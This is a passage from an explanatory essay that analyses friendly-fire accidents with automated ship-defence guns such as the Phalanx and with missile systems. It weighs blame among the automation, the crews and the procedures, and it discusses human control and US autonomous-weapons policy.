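| Stark, May 1987 | Nothing | Left the gun in stand-by | Two Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors |
| El Paso, October 1989 | A target drone, then the same drone as it fell | Held the exercise with another ship within reach of the gun | Rounds killed an officer on the Iwo Jima and injured a petty officer |
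| Jarrett, February 1991 | Radar decoys from the battleship Missouri | Left the gun in an automatic mode near the Missouri | Four rounds hit the Missouri but injured nobody |
| Yūgiri, June 1996 | The tow aircraft | Gave the order to fire without confirming where the aircraft was | The aircraft crashed; both airmen survived |

The El Paso accident must have happened before 13 October, the date many accounts give, because the newspaper report they cite was published before then.

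The Antrim's gun hit the right target, but the wreckage bounced off the sea into the ship, and the drone's leftover fuel started a fire. A greater distance between the drone and the ship might have saved the instructor, but better target recognition would not have.

The Phalanx guns on the El Paso and the Jarrett fired at objects that were not threats. The El Paso's gun hit its target drone, then fired at the falling wreck as if it were a new attack. During the Gulf War, an Iraqi battery fired missiles and the Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that draws a missile's radar away from a ship. The Jarrett's gun fired at the chaff while the Missouri was two or three nautical miles away.

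The Yūgiri's gun made neither of these mistakes. It fired at a real aircraft flying towards the ship, as its designers intended, but the crew wanted it to fire at something else. In all four accidents in which a Phalanx fired, though, the gun had no information about which people or ships it might endanger, so their safety depended on where the crews and planners had put them.

The attack on the Stark shows the opposite danger, that of a gun that is not ready to fire. It killed 37 people, while the four firing accidents killed two. The comparison is rough, since the Stark's crew made other mistakes and a working Phalanx might not have stopped both missiles, but it helps explain why navies accept some risk from automatic fire. In January 2024, a missile launched by Yemen's Houthi movement came within one nautical mile of the American destroyer Gravely before the ship's Phalanx destroyed it,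 National Security Journal reported.

Nobody was attacking the Yūgiri on 4 June 1996. If the crew had waited for the Intruder to pass, they would have lost only a practice shot.

### The gun, the officer or the whole arrangement?

People can reasonably blame the automation, because the gun used no IFF signals and had no camera, so it could not distinguish a friendly aircraft from a target. Scharre calls this kind of weakness "brittleness", meaning that an automated system follows its instructions even when a person would see that they no longer make sense.

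The usual reply is that the navy knew about this limit and relied on people to work around it. IFF would not have fully solved the problem either. In March 2003 a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's IFF failed to correct the mistake. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that IFF had already performed poorly in many training exercises.

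A better safeguard became available later. The US Army's C-RAM system, which uses a land version of Phalanx to defend bases against rockets and mortar rounds, automatically creates a "Do Not Engage Sector" around friendly aircraft, according to Scharre. A person must still approve each target.

Such a sector might well have saved the Intruder. The aircraft and its target approached from the same direction, so a gun blocked from firing towards the aircraft could not have hit it while aiming at the target. Once the aircraft had crossed to the other side of the ship, the gun could have fired at the target. But C-RAM relies on a network of radars outside the gun, which the early ship-mounted versions lacked. Engineers could build this protection by the mid-2000s, but that does not show that Japan neglected an available device in 1996.

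The official finding supports a different reading, that the accident was plain human error. Walker-Munro and Assaad offer a useful test for blame, although they do not apply it to the real accident. They ask whether a person knew the relevant facts, had a suitable alternative and was free to choose it. The gunnery officer could have found out where the aircraft was and could have waited, since no attack forced a quick decision. On those points the case against the officer is strong, but the captain's blame is harder to judge without knowing when the order came.

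Ding argues for looking beyond the findings of military investigators, because they often come from the same operating community as the crew and tend to avoid questions about design and procurement. The 153-page official report on the Vincennes referred to the captain more than 70 times but never mentioned RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

Yet the design had made the crew's task harder. An RCA engineer with combat experience had argued unsuccessfully for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. The crew therefore had to compare successive heights themselves during a fight. Ding blames a development process in which sailors could comment only briefly at the start, or near the end, when changes were expensive.

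The published Yūgiri finding also lists two officers' mistakes and leaves out the design of the gun and the drill. This resemblance is only suggestive, since a fuller Japanese report may have covered both. There is also no evidence that a confusing display misled the gunnery officer. The known error was a failure to check the aircraft's position, which could have happened even with a perfect control panel. Ding's argument would apply more directly if the panel turned out not to have shown clearly which contact the gun was following.

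The remaining possibility is that the whole arrangement was at fault, because it left very little between an order to fire, a fast gun and a crewed aircraft. A close parallel is the second Patriot shootdown, on 2 April 2003, which killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. After the Tornado accident, crews had kept their batteries in standby. When a false missile track appeared, an operator brought the battery to "ready", apparently without realising or remembering that it was set to fire automatically. Scharre wrote that in automatic mode, the command to go to "ready" was "tantamount to an order to fire".

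If the Yūgiri's gun was in automatic mode, something similar may have happened there. The gunnery officer presumably meant the order to apply to the towed target, but a Phalanx in automatic mode attacks anything that meets its criteria, regardless of what the officer intended.

This explanation best accounts for how a short lapse became a shootdown, and it does not excuse the officer. But it is easy to overstate, because the order was not quite the only safeguard. The captain was also supposed to catch a mistake. The accident is also a poor example of what the sociologist Charles Perrow called a "normal accident", in which small failures combine in ways that designers could hardly foresee, because anyone planning the drill could have foreseen that the gun might fire before the aircraft had passed.

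Scharre's point about repetition is more useful here. Even a very small chance of error produces accidents if crews run the risk often enough. During the Iraq invasion, 60 Patriot batteries were deployed while aircraft flew 41,000 missions, so there were millions of possible encounters. Target-towing flights are far fewer, but each one deliberately sends a friendly aircraft towards a loaded gun. Japan had taken part in RIMPAC for sixteen years without such an accident, which could mean that the procedure was safe or that crews had been careful or lucky.

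The accident is less informative about weapons that search for targets over a wide area. The gun was bolted to a ship, had a range of a couple of kilometres and was near people who could switch it off. Scharre worries most about a weapon that keeps attacking the wrong targets across a large region, or many identical weapons that fail together, neither of which could have happened with the Yūgiri's gun.

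### Would a human decision have prevented it?

Putting a person in charge of every shot would not rule out friendly fire. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile hit one jet after its crew had ejected, and the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other.

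USS Gettysburg fired long-range SM-2 missiles, not a Phalanx, and its captain made the decision to fire. The crew mistook the jets for Houthi cruise missiles. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* described a ship with failing equipment. Its identification friend or foe (IFF) system had broken down repeatedly, and the sailors on watch did not know that it was not working. Link 16, the radio network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had also been unreliable.

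Human mistakes made this worse. People on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, Marine Corps Times reported, and the two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly". Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer running the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

The investigators did not accept the faulty equipment as an excuse. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that watchstanders across the carrier's group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The investigators held the captain responsible, and the Navy had already replaced him in early 2025.

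The cruiser had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group. According to the U.S. Navy summary of the findings, the causes were too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, the practice of challenging a colleague or superior who is about to make a mistake. Similarly, the Yūgiri's captain did not notice the gunnery officer's error.

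But the captain of the Gettysburg did not know that the jets were friendly, while people on the Yūgiri knew that the tow aircraft was friendly. The Yūgiri's gun could not use that knowledge, and the crew did not apply it in time. A rule that a person must approve each shot would not have helped the Gettysburg, where this was already the practice. It could have helped the Yūgiri if the gun was in automatic mode, provided that the person approving the shot first checked where the aircraft was.

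Repairs and training may matter as much as the choice between human and automatic fire. The War Zone reported that by December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and had found that the IFF problem affected other ships too.

This evidence is consistent with Scharre's narrower claim for human control, that people cannot prevent every mistaken attack but can stop a faulty weapon from repeating it. Even this limited control worked poorly on the Gettysburg, where the second missile followed the first by about a minute, although the ship did track a third friendly jet without firing at it.

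### How US policy treats defensive guns

US policy has restricted supervised defensive guns less than other autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in January 2023, required senior officials to review most new autonomous systems before development and again before use. It exempted supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided they target objects, not people. A Phalanx in automatic mode fits that exemption.
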